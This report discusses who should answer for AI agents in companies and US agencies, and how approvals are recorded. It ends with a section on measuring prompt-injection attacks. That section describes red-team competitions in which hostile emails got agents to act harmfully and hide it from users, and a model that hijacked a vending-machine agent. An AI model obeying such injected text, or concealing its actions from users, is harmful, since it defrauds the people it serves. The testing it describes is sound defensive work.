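ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies supply most of an argument that the CISO should answer for AI agents, although they do not draw that conclusion themselves. They reason that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. They add that the distinction between AI risks and other security risks fades as organisations build AI into their work. Existing security frameworks already contain proven methods for managing such risks, including identity management, continuous monitoring and incident response, so organisations should handle AI security within those frameworks.

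The agencies do not name an owner, so their position supports making the CISO accountable only if we also assume that whoever runs the security frameworks should answer for everything those frameworks cover. Cooper (2026) comes closer to naming an owner in *The new AI risk problem no one leader fully owns*, which describes CISOs as becoming "the enterprise trust authority" as AI governance breaks down.

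But agent risk is wider than AI security. If the accounts-payable agent misreads a legitimate invoice and pays too much, the company loses money without a security breach. The CISO did not choose the model and cannot judge whether the agent saves enough work to justify an occasional error. An executive who answers for every loss but gets no credit for the savings will also tend to refuse agents that would benefit the company. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, so following the existing frameworks may not be enough.

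A company could make the CISO answer for attacks and someone else answer for malfunctions. This would fit the CISO's expertise much better than answering for both. But right after an agent makes a wrong payment, nobody knows whether an attack caused it, so the company would have to finish the investigation to learn who should have been in charge of it.

A more practical argument for making the CISO the owner applies to small companies, where the CISO may be the only executive with logs, staff on call and experience of incidents. A slightly unsuitable owner is better than none. This argument still requires the company to have a CISO. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, and only 49% reported that their organisation had a CISO.

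### The case for the CAIO

The CAIO's staff choose the model, write its accuracy tests and decide when to install a new version. They can therefore prevent many failures that the security office would only see afterwards. The CAIO also gets much of the credit when agents save money. If someone else answers for the losses, the CAIO has a reason to launch too many agents. Making the CAIO answer for the losses as well would correct that incentive, and the company would know who is accountable before it determined whether a failure was an attack or a malfunction.

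But the CAIO, whose role was created to put AI to use, would then be judging their own projects. A new agent produces savings within a quarter, while a successful prompt injection attack may come years later, or never. An executive whose bonus depends on adoption will be tempted to interpret a poor test result leniently, and may have left the company by the time an attack succeeds.

A sales director both pursues revenue and answers for bad deals, and companies manage that conflict by having someone else check the figures. The CAIO could answer for agents in the same way if the CISO had a veto and reported separately to the chief executive. That seems reasonable, but once the company has such checks, the argument from incentives applies at least as well to the head of accounts payable, who also benefits from the agent and knows far more about invoices. A CAIO who answers for a hundred agents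 in twenty departments will know little about most of them.

### A separate AI risk executive

If the CAIO is too keen on AI and the CISO sees only part of the risk, a company could appoint someone else. In an interview for *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026), Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, argues that most companies discuss how AI can speed up the business before they discuss security, which opens gaps that attackers can exploit. He argues that a board can consider the two together only if someone has the specific job of examining the risk every day and reporting on it regularly. He therefore recommends that each company formally give that job to one executive, with the board's backing.

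Whelan would accept the CISO in the role, and cares more about having one responsible executive than about which executive it is. The case for a separate post also depends on both the CISO and the CAIO being unsuitable, which the objections to each partly support.

Whelan also concedes that the appointee may struggle, because the job is largely to tell colleagues to slow down. A newcomer with no engineers and no control over the logs would depend on the CAIO and the CISO for almost every fact. The appointment might then worsen the problem of many hands by adding another person who shares responsibility. Whelan suggests drawing on leaders who already deal with risk, such as the general counsel or the chief risk officer. This would help with status, but less with judging whether an agent can be trusted with a supplier's bank details.

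It is also unclear how much backing boards would give. In the IANS and Artico benchmark, only 21% of companies with at least $10 billion in revenue and 9% of smaller ones had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI. Between 43% and 48% had no plans for one. A board can supervise AI through its audit or risk committee instead, so these figures probably understate how many boards pay attention to AI.

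Companies have been quicker to create a different post, the head of AI security, which Hinton describes as a security leader responsible for AI risk. Among the largest companies, 65% have one, but only 18% make it a dedicated job, while 47% combine it with another leadership role. Among companies with under $1 billion in revenue, the corresponding figures are 6% and 38%. Coker gives only the 6%, which makes the post look much rarer at smaller companies than it is.

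A combined post may be a substantial job or just a new line in an existing manager's job description. Either way, it does not settle who answers for an agent. Since 65% of the largest companies have a head of AI security but only 7% make the CISO accountable for AI governance, at least 58% have a security leader working on AI risk while another executive, or nobody, has primary accountability. That can work well, as long as the head of AI security does not end up answering for agents just because the title sounds right.

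### The business owner answers, and both offices can block

The head of accounts payable already answers for the invoices that clerks pay. Giving some of the clerks' work to an agent does not obviously change that, any more than buying an accounting program did. The head of accounts payable also decides what the agent is for, benefits from the savings, and knows whether paying a supplier late is worse than paying the wrong amount. This manager lacks technical knowledge, which the CAIO and the CISO can supply as advice. Giving both offices the power to block an agent protects the company when the manager ignores or does not understand that advice.

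Deloitte similarly says the CISO should help define security controls "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". This is a consultancy's recommendation, and its survey did not compare losses at companies that assign accountability differently.

A critic could say that the head of accounts payable cannot judge a prompt-injection test and will sign whatever the CAIO's staff provide. Accountability would then be a formality until something went wrong, when the company would blame a middle manager who had even less power than the CISO to resist the project.

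Managers often answer for equipment they could not build or inspect themselves. A factory manager, for example, relies on an engineer to say whether a boiler is safe. The head of accounts payable can answer for an agent without knowing how its model represents text, but needs to be told that a stranger with the agent's email address might be able to redirect payments of up to $5,000 each, and that the company might not notice until a supplier complained. The manager can then weigh that risk against the hours saved. The CISO would answer for a review that missed some of the agent's permissions, and the CAIO for tests that covered only honest invoices.

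A business owner cannot fully answer for systems that departments share. If dozens of departments use the same model, no single business owner can decide to replace it, and the same malicious email might work on all of their agents. Somebody above the departments has to answer for these systems. The CAIO is the natural choice for a shared model and the CISO for a shared identity system.

Whoever can block an agent should have to answer for that decision. An office that never has to explain a refusal will probably refuse too often, since it won't be blamed for an agent that never runs. In Splunk's survey, 71% of CISOs named differences over how much risk to accept as an obstacle to working with other executives, so disputes are likely even when everyone agrees on the facts. The company could require written reasons for a veto and let the business owner appeal to the chief executive. In an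 emergency, the agent should be shut off first and stay off until someone has heard the argument. Deloitte advises companies to decide in advance which events trigger a pause, and to measure how long it takes to revoke an agent's access.

This arrangement seems the best of the four for an agent that does one department's work, mainly because the person who answers for the agent can also change its job. In a small company without a CAIO, the CISO may have to give both kinds of advice, so it is even more useful for someone else to answer for the result.

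### When security chiefs take the blame

CISOs have some reason to worry when ownership of AI risk is vague. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that companies could blame CISOs for AI incidents that CISOs cannot prevent, and cites experts who want CISOs to have authority that matches their accountability. In Splunk's survey, 78% of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. The question covered security incidents in general, so the increase may have little to do with AI.

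The complaint rests on the principle that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not have prevented. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and the CISO usually does not decide whether a department gets an agent. The complaint seems justified if the CISO had no veto, but it is much weaker if the CISO had one and chose not to use it. Someone who cannot make an agent safe may still be able to stop it from running.

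Two American cases prompted much of the concern about personal liability. In the first, hackers stole the details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers in 2016. According to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, a jury later convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, on two charges over an attempted cover-up, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023.

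The charges were obstruction of justice and misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime. According to a court summary filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), Sullivan tried to hide the breach while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's data security. Uber had treated the hack as a "bug bounty", a reward for outsiders who report flaws, and had the hackers sign nondisclosure agreements. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025) reports that the appeal judges upheld the conviction in March 2025, finding that these steps did not make the conduct legal. Sullivan was still seeking a Supreme Court review in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026).

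In October 2023, after the 2020 Sunburst attack, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, over what the company had told investors. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) says that a court threw out most of the claims in July 2024 but let a narrow set of fraud claims over certain cybersecurity disclosures proceed against Brown. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest "with prejudice", so it cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion, which leaves room for similar cases against other people.

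Sullivan's crime was concealment, and the surviving claims against Brown concerned public statements. Neither case made a security chief liable simply for failing to stop an attack, so the two cases give little support to the fear that a CISO will be prosecuted because an agent followed a hidden instruction. But a CISO can spend years in court without being found liable, as Brown did for more than two years. A board can also dismiss a CISO over an incident without going to court.

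American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would discourage CISOs from documenting weaknesses, in case their words were later used against them. That would be especially harmful with agents, because a business owner relies on the CISO's written assessment to understand what a stranger's email could do. The Uber case gives CISOs the opposite incentive, because hiding a breach led to a conviction. If an outsider redirects one of the manufacturer's payments and then offers to keep quiet for a fee, calling the fee a bug bounty will not protect the CISO.

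Clear ownership may also affect how confident CISOs are about managing AI risk. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* describes a survey in which CISOs who were pessimistic about managing that risk over the next 24 months reported less clear ownership of governance and weaker control of budgets. This is only an association, and pessimists may describe everything more gloomily. But a CISO with a budget can pay for the controls an agent needs, and one with a veto can refuse to let the agent run without them. A CISO with neither can still object in writing and ask the business owner to sign the decision to go ahead.

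## Risk acceptance and security authorisation

Approving an AI agent takes two decisions, because a business owner can accept the agent's risk without knowing whether someone could steal its password. In risk acceptance, a named person records a decision to proceed because the use is worth the risk that remains after controls. In security authorisation, an official formally decides that an information system is secure enough to operate. Few companies publish how they make these decisions, but the US federal government publishes its rules and some of the results.

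### How US agencies approve high-impact AI

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes management rules for federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21. It gave every agency 60 days to name a CAIO and a year to apply minimum safeguards to its "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's civil rights, access to credit, or health. It can be high-impact even if a human checks every decision.

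The CAIO sets up the process for high-impact AI, but another official can accept the risk. Before a high-impact system goes into use, staff test it and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment. The reviewer has no veto, but any comments go to the official who will accept the risk, and that official has to sign. Vought encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the system's mission outcome, similar to what a company would call the business owner.

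Large agencies also need an AI governance board. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs it, the CAIO is vice-chair, and the members must include people responsible for cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. The cybersecurity seat is the most obvious way for the CISO to take part in the process.

Security authorisation follows an older set of OMB rules, Circular A-130. A senior official reviews an assessment of the system's security controls and decides whether the system may operate. In footnote 22 of M-25-21, Vought writes that accepting the risk of an AI use is separate from authorising an information system and does not replace it. An agency with a high-impact agent therefore needs both risk acceptance and security authorisation.

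M-25-21 seems to have stayed in force, since the White House list of OMB memoranda up to 24 June 2026 contains nothing that replaces it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds contract terms for buying language models and lapses after two years. In September 2026 an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that it left the legal definitions unchanged for now. The General Services Administration (GSA) now has a "Chief SI Officer", according to its *SI governance*. Some agencies still use "AI", Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

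### Passing one process and failing the other

Suppose a benefits agency builds an agent that decides whether people keep their disability payments. The agent runs on a well-protected server, has its own login and can reach only the files it needs, so it gets security authorisation. But it often wrongly ends payments when medical records are handwritten, and the people affected have no quick way to appeal. The official responsible for the decision should refuse to accept that risk.

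The manufacturer's accounts-payable agent could have the opposite problem. It might match invoices more accurately than the clerks and save hundreds of hours a month, so the head of accounts payable gladly accepts an occasional error. But the CISO's staff might find that it logs in with a clerk's account and can read the payroll files. Its usefulness is no reason to authorise it in that state, and the problem may take only a few days to fix.

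An agent can also pass both processes without anyone testing it for prompt injection. The AI staff measure accuracy on past invoices, while the security staff check passwords, patches, encryption and logs, and each office may assume that the other has tested the agent against hostile emails. The federal rules leave some room for this mistake. Vought lists adversaries manipulating AI among the causes of AI risk, but excludes some risks to the security and confidentiality of the data that goes into a model. If an email made the agent pay a false invoice, that would fit the AI process, but if the same email made it reveal another supplier's bank details, that would look more like a matter for security authorisation. One test could cover both cases if someone were assigned to run it.

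Many agents would never go through the AI process. A federal accounts-payable agent would probably not count as high-impact, since paying for cardboard boxes hardly affects anyone's rights or safety. It would need a security authorisation, but M-25-21 would not require anyone to review an impact assessment or sign for the remaining risk. OMB defined the high-impact category by the harm that AI could do, mainly to the public, and not by whether an agent reads text from strangers. A company that borrows the federal model should therefore add its own rule, such as requiring both a security authorisation and a signed AI risk acceptance for any agent that reads outside text and can spend money or disclose data.

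### Waivers and pilots

A federal CAIO can waive one or more of the AI safeguards for a particular system. The CAIO must first find, in writing, that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. OMB does not let the CAIO delegate this power. The CAIO must certify every year that each waiver is still valid, and tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking one. The agency must normally publish a summary. The power covers only the AI safeguards, so a CAIO cannot use it to excuse an agent from security authorisation.

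Agencies have interpreted the power differently. The National Archives lets its CAIO grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lets its CAIO waive any requirement in a directive that took effect in September 2026, including the bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a prohibition with "its own off switch" is hardly a prohibition, since a waiver needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices and never expires.

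The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. OMB's annual certification should therefore still apply when the CAIO waives one of OMB's safeguards, but it is less clear what limits a waiver of the department's own bans. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told Wilkinson that any competent CAIO could put together a justification. The lack of an outside reviewer seems the bigger flaw, because an expiry date does little good if the same person decides whether to renew the waiver.

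Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration, the CAIO certifies them and the agency tracks them centrally. Where possible, people should be able to opt in or out, and the agency should still apply whatever safeguards are feasible. Vought sets no numerical limits on scale or duration, so a CAIO could certify a pilot for two weeks or for a year.

The exemption is useful because some things are hard to learn without real users, such as whether clerks notice an agent's mistakes. But an attacker's email works just as well on an agent in a pilot as on one in full use. The manufacturer could sensibly try its agent for four weeks on invoices from ten suppliers, with a clerk approving every payment. If the agent could schedule payments on its own from the first day, the company would in effect be running a live agent with less paperwork than a live agent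 normally requires.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA said that the proper guardrails were in place for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had posted no update.

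Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy's CAIO had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the department had classified the tool as not high-impact and it therefore did not need the review.

Some agencies changed a system's classification instead. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Reclassifying a system removes all the minimum safeguards at once, whereas a waiver removes only those it lists and must be recertified each year. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is seldom a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But reclassification gives an agency an easy way to avoid the safeguards, so someone outside the project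 ought to check the decision.

Hiring software shows how fine the distinction can be. Vought presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for screening job applicants. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, advised in August 2026 that tools which support the evaluation of applicants are probably not high-impact. Whether a tool merely supports a decision depends on how people use it. If a recruiter reads only the twenty applications that the software ranks highest, the ranking rules out the rest.

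An agency that reports no high-impact AI may have failed to identify it. The Small Business Administration identified none before the deadline. In September its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses and for an AI governance board, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). OMB had wanted large agencies to have boards by July 2025. Also in September, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the Internal Revenue Service had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

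### When the promoter also oversees the risk

CAIOs have a conflict of interest. M-25-21 makes them responsible both for promoting AI and for overseeing how their agencies manage its risks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) suggests dividing these roles by risk, with CAIOs promoting lower-risk AI and mitigating the risks of higher-impact AI. But the CAIO sets up the process that determines which systems are high-impact, and can certify pilots and waive safeguards. A CAIO who wants to show quick results has a reason to use these powers leniently.

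GSA's rules concentrate the two duties further. *Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA* (GSA, 2025) makes the agency's CAIO responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing compliance. An AI Safety Team, which reports to the CAIO, judges proposed uses and enforces security policies, including authorisations to operate. One team can therefore make sure that no system goes live without both approval of its use and authorisation to operate. But a team member who wants to delay a project the CAIO favours has to raise the objection with the CAIO.

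If risk oversight were taken away from the CAIO altogether, the new overseer would depend on the CAIO's staff as much as a separate AI risk executive would. It seems better to leave the CAIO in charge of the process and give certain decisions to someone else.

Independent review helps only if the reviewer is independent. Vought requires only that the reviewer work in the agency and have had no part in development, so the reviewer could be a colleague from the CAIO's office. The CAIO can also waive the review, as happened at the Department of Energy. A company could improve on this with little effort by drawing reviewers from internal audit or the legal department, and by requiring the CAIO to get another executive's signature before skipping a review. These reviewers would still need some technical help, but they could at least ask why the tests used only invoices from honest suppliers.

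A common superior can settle disagreements that remain after review. At GSA, the team must send high-impact uses to the governance board for a final decision. According to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, the Deputy Administrator chairs the board, the CAIO co-chairs it and the CISO is a member. The CISO can therefore object in front of the CAIO's superior and hear the reply.

This works less well when one person holds several posts. According to OPM's compliance plan, the same official is CIO, CAIO and vice-chair of the board that reviews impact assessments and waiver requests. If the CISO of such an agency reports to the CIO, as is common, they can't object to an AI project without opposing their own manager. The CISO then needs a direct route to the board's chair, preferably one that people use often enough that using it doesn't look like defiance.

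### When security does not pay for delay

Conversely, the security office may block too much, because it does not bear the cost of delay. If the CISO's staff spend six months reviewing a safe agent, another department loses the savings.

In a White House announcement when OMB released M-25-21, the federal CIO, Greg Barbaccia, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for most of a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI. Barbaccia gave no figures and did not single out security reviews, so his statement is weak evidence that CISOs are causing the gap. It does show how officials responsible for modernising the government see delay.

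A company can estimate the cost of delay. If a clerk spends three minutes on each of the 10,000 emails that the manufacturer receives in a month, the agent could save up to 500 hours a month, worth $20,000 at $40 an hour. Four fraudulent payments at the $5,000 limit would cost the same. If the CISO asks for another month of review, the head of accounts payable can reasonably ask whether the extra work is likely to prevent more than four such payments over the agent's lifetime. A search through everything that the agent's login can reach may well do so, but a third draft of a policy document probably would not. The comparison makes sense only if the company has capped its losses, because without a cap one successful fraudulent email might lead to far more than four payments.

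Time limits are another remedy. The company could give the security office, say, fifteen working days to approve an agent, refuse it, or name the exact change that would make it acceptable. If the deadline passes without a decision, the request should go to the common superior. Automatic approval, which some managers would prefer, would let agents go live with the least examination when the security office was busiest.

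Security staff can also do more of the work in advance. DHS wants to move towards continuous authorisation and to give AI developers access to systems that are already secure, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Under continuous authorisation, staff monitor a system's controls all the time and spend less effort on large periodic reviews. An agent built on such a system could start sooner because much of the checking would already be done. But monitoring that detects a missing patch may not show that a new model is easier to fool, so somebody would still have to retest the agent's behaviour.

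### A one-page approval record

The manufacturer can put both decisions about its accounts-payable agent on one page. The record below assumes that the company has removed the agent's ability to edit bank details and added a weekly limit for each supplier.

| Entry | The manufacturer's record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and schedule payments, saving up to 500 clerk-hours a month |
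| Permissions | Read the invoice mailbox; look up orders; schedule payments of up to $5,000 each and $10,000 a week per supplier, only to bank accounts on file |
| Evidence | Accuracy on past invoices; a prompt-injection test of this model with these tools; a list of everything the agent's login can reach; a timed test of the off switch |
| Remaining risk | Loss of up to $10,000 a week for each account on file that an attacker controls; occasional wrong or late payments to honest suppliers |
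| Signatories | The head of accounts payable accepts the risk; the CISO authorises the system; the CAIO confirms that the tests cover this version |
| Expiry | Six months after the last signature |
| Changes that void it | A new tool, a new model, a higher payment limit or a new source of text |

The payment system has to enforce the limits in the permissions entry. The company can then estimate the remaining risk in dollars. A hidden instruction can no longer cause a payment to an unknown account, but a dishonest supplier, or a fraudster who had persuaded a clerk to add an account to the file, could still use such an instruction to get a false invoice paid. At $10,000 a week, a fraud that went unnoticed for a month would cost about $40,000. The head of accounts payable can weigh that figure against the savings.

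Each signatory is responsible for something different, so the page should list what each signature covers. If the CISO signs under a vague heading such as "approved", investigators may later treat the signature as an endorsement of the whole project. The independent reviewer's comments should be attached, including any that the head of accounts payable overruled. If the CISO or the CAIO refuses to sign, the record goes to the chief executive with a written reason and an estimate of what the delay will cost.

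The expiry date matters even if nobody changes the agent, since attackers learn new methods and staff forget why they granted a permission. Six months is a guess, and a company might choose three months for its first agent and a year for one with a long record without incidents. The agent should lose access to the payment tool at expiry unless all three people sign again, which gives the head of accounts payable a strong reason to start the renewal early.

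Changes to an agent usually matter more than scheduled dates in deciding when to review its authorisation. OMB defines a "significant modification" as one that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. GSA requires system owners to register such changes with its AI Safety Team. The definition is sensible, but the person applying it will often be the one who wants the change. A list of specific changes that count as significant leaves less room for dispute.

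Suppose the company gives the agent a tool for sending emails to suppliers. An attacker who could previously aim only for a false payment might now get the agent to send out other suppliers' prices. All three signatures should lapse, because the agent has a new purpose, a new permission and a risk that nobody has tested. Replacing the model doesn't change the agent's purpose or permissions, but the earlier test results no longer describe the agent. The CAIO's staff would have to repeat the tests, and the head of accounts payable would have to review the results before accepting the risk again.

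A higher payment limit is the easiest of these changes to overlook. An administrator can raise the limit from $5,000 to $20,000 in a minute, perhaps to help clerks clear a backlog at the end of the quarter, without changing the model or its accuracy. But one bad payment can then cost $10,000 instead of $5,000, and only the weekly limit for each supplier keeps it from costing more. If the administrator also raises the weekly limit to $20,000, the possible weekly loss doubles and exceeds the $10,000 that the head of accounts payable accepted.

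People will sometimes forget to report a change, and a vendor may update a model without drawing attention to it. The company can have ordinary software compare the agent's model version, tools and limits with the approval record every time the agent starts, and withhold the payment tool if anything differs. The agent can then still sort invoices while the clerks make the payments.

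## What a prompt-injection test measures

In a prompt-injection test, people or software send an agent hostile instructions and count how often it follows them. This is a form of red-teaming, which means authorised attacks on one's own system to find weaknesses. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. A rate of 2% may be reassuring or alarming, depending on who wrote the attacks and how often a real attacker could try. The manufacturer's approval record lists a prompt-injection test among the evidence for its accounts-payable agent, but that entry could refer to an afternoon of testing with twenty old attack emails or a month of testing by a skilled attacker.

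### How to specify a test

The result of a prompt-injection test means little unless testers first define the attacker's goal, where hostile text enters, the agent's configuration, the number of attempts and the criterion for success.

The most obvious goal for someone attacking the accounts-payable agent is to get a false invoice paid. An attacker might also want the agent to pay a genuine invoice twice, or to hold back a competitor's payment. Success rates can differ greatly between goals. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, covers five goals, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but they seldom got the agent to hand over a large amount of data. They often got it to run a malicious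 program, so one of the most damaging goals was also one of the easier ones, which the average alone doesn't show.

The entry point matters because the agent reads emails, attachments and purchase orders. If the testers put hostile text only in the body of an email, they learn nothing about attachments, where many suppliers put their invoices.

The results of a prompt-injection test can vary with the agent's configuration, which includes the model version, the standing instructions, the tools and permissions, and any filters that screen text. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

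It is easy to leave vague what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a hostile email gets the agent to request a payment of $8,000, and the payment system refuses because of the $5,000 limit. The model has failed, but the company has lost nothing. Testers should record both facts, because the next email might ask for $4,800, which the limit would allow. They should also decide how to treat a false invoice that contains no instruction. If the agent pays it, that is ordinary fraud rather than prompt injection, but the company still loses the money.

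### A competition with 464 attackers

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition in late 2025 with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, with $40,000 in prizes. Participants hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

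The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In each, a user had already asked an agent to do an ordinary task, and the participant wrote one piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. In one scenario, the agent was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker wanted it to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also graded the agent's final reply, and the attack counted as successful only if the reply gave the user no sign of it.

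Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13.

These percentages depend on the denominator, so a vendor and a critic could correctly quote different figures for the same data. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. They submitted 67,634 attempts, so the same 8,648 successes make up 12.8% of submissions.

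The rule about concealment also lowers the rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid the attack in its reply in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. At the manufacturer, the 16% figure is more relevant because nobody reads the agent's reply before the money leaves, so a theft can succeed even if the reply reveals it.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single round of attack, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they were aiming for. That reasoning correctly accounts for the attackers' information but not their skill, and the rates average over everyone who took part. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and many failures came from people with less experience. An expert with the same information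 might well have succeeded more often than the 0.5% rate against Opus.

A CAIO who buys the most capable model won't necessarily get a robust one. In this competition, a model's score on a hard science exam correlated only weakly with its resistance to attack, and with 13 models the correlation could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but the advice to check robustness separately from capability is still sound.

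### Testing a model and testing a deployed agent

The competition mainly tested models. Dziemian and colleagues had the vendors that normally apply filters turn them off, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fair. Many of the results the models received came from simulated tools. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a company runs its agent with the filters on, behind a payment system with its own limits.

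A test of a deployed agent includes all of that. OpenAI trained a model, GPT‑Red, to attack other models, and the company's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes its attack on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The model was given a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

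None of these actions would show up in an average over hundreds of generic scenarios. They were possible because this agent could set prices without a check by anyone else, and the $0.50 minimum price did not prevent them. Requiring each price to exceed the purchase cost would have stopped two of the three, however easy the model was to fool.

Conversely, a model that resists nearly every attack in a benchmark may do worse inside an agent whose standing instructions tell it to "follow any handling notes in the supplier's email". The manufacturer would find that out only by testing its own agent, preferably on a copy with a fake payment system. Some testing of finished products is now public. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has set up a three-week competition with prizes for indirect attacks on agents in the software that customers use.

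### Why a jailbreak score is no substitute

Vendors often publish jailbreak and prompt-injection results side by side. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two attacks by whose intentions the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, users try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon, whereas a prompt injection works against the user.

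A model can be good at resisting jailbreaks and bad at resisting injections, because the actions attackers try to trigger with injections are often harmless in themselves. No developer would train a model to refuse to schedule a $3,200 payment. The agent has to notice that the request came from the wrong person, and training to refuse dangerous questions may not help much with that.

Results for direct prompt injection are also easy to misapply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. That figure would be useful for a public chatbot, but the manufacturer's CISO should look for the one on hostile text in emails and documents.

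### Measuring usefulness at the same time

An agent that refuses to process any invoice has an attack success rate of zero. OpenAI writes in its account of GPT-Red that a model that does less is harder to attack, but "that is not useful robustness". When it trained GPT-Red against other models, it rewarded those models both for resisting an attack and for completing their original task.

The manufacturer should therefore run legitimate invoices through the same version of the agent that it tests against attacks, and report both results together. The legitimate sample should include emails that look a little like attacks, because an agent trained to be suspicious of commands may set them aside. For example, a supplier may reasonably write "please disregard our previous invoice" or "pay the attached before Friday or we will stop deliveries".

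Suppose a new filter wrongly holds back 5% of the 10,000 emails that arrive each month. The clerks would have to handle those 500 emails, which at three minutes each would take 25 of the 500 hours that the agent saves. A real reduction in fraud would probably justify the extra work. If the filter held back half the mail, half the time saved would be lost, and the head of accounts payable would have good reason to ask for the filter to be switched off. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks on filters contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also stop many honest messages.

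### What a clean result can prove

An attacker who can send an email can usually try more than once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

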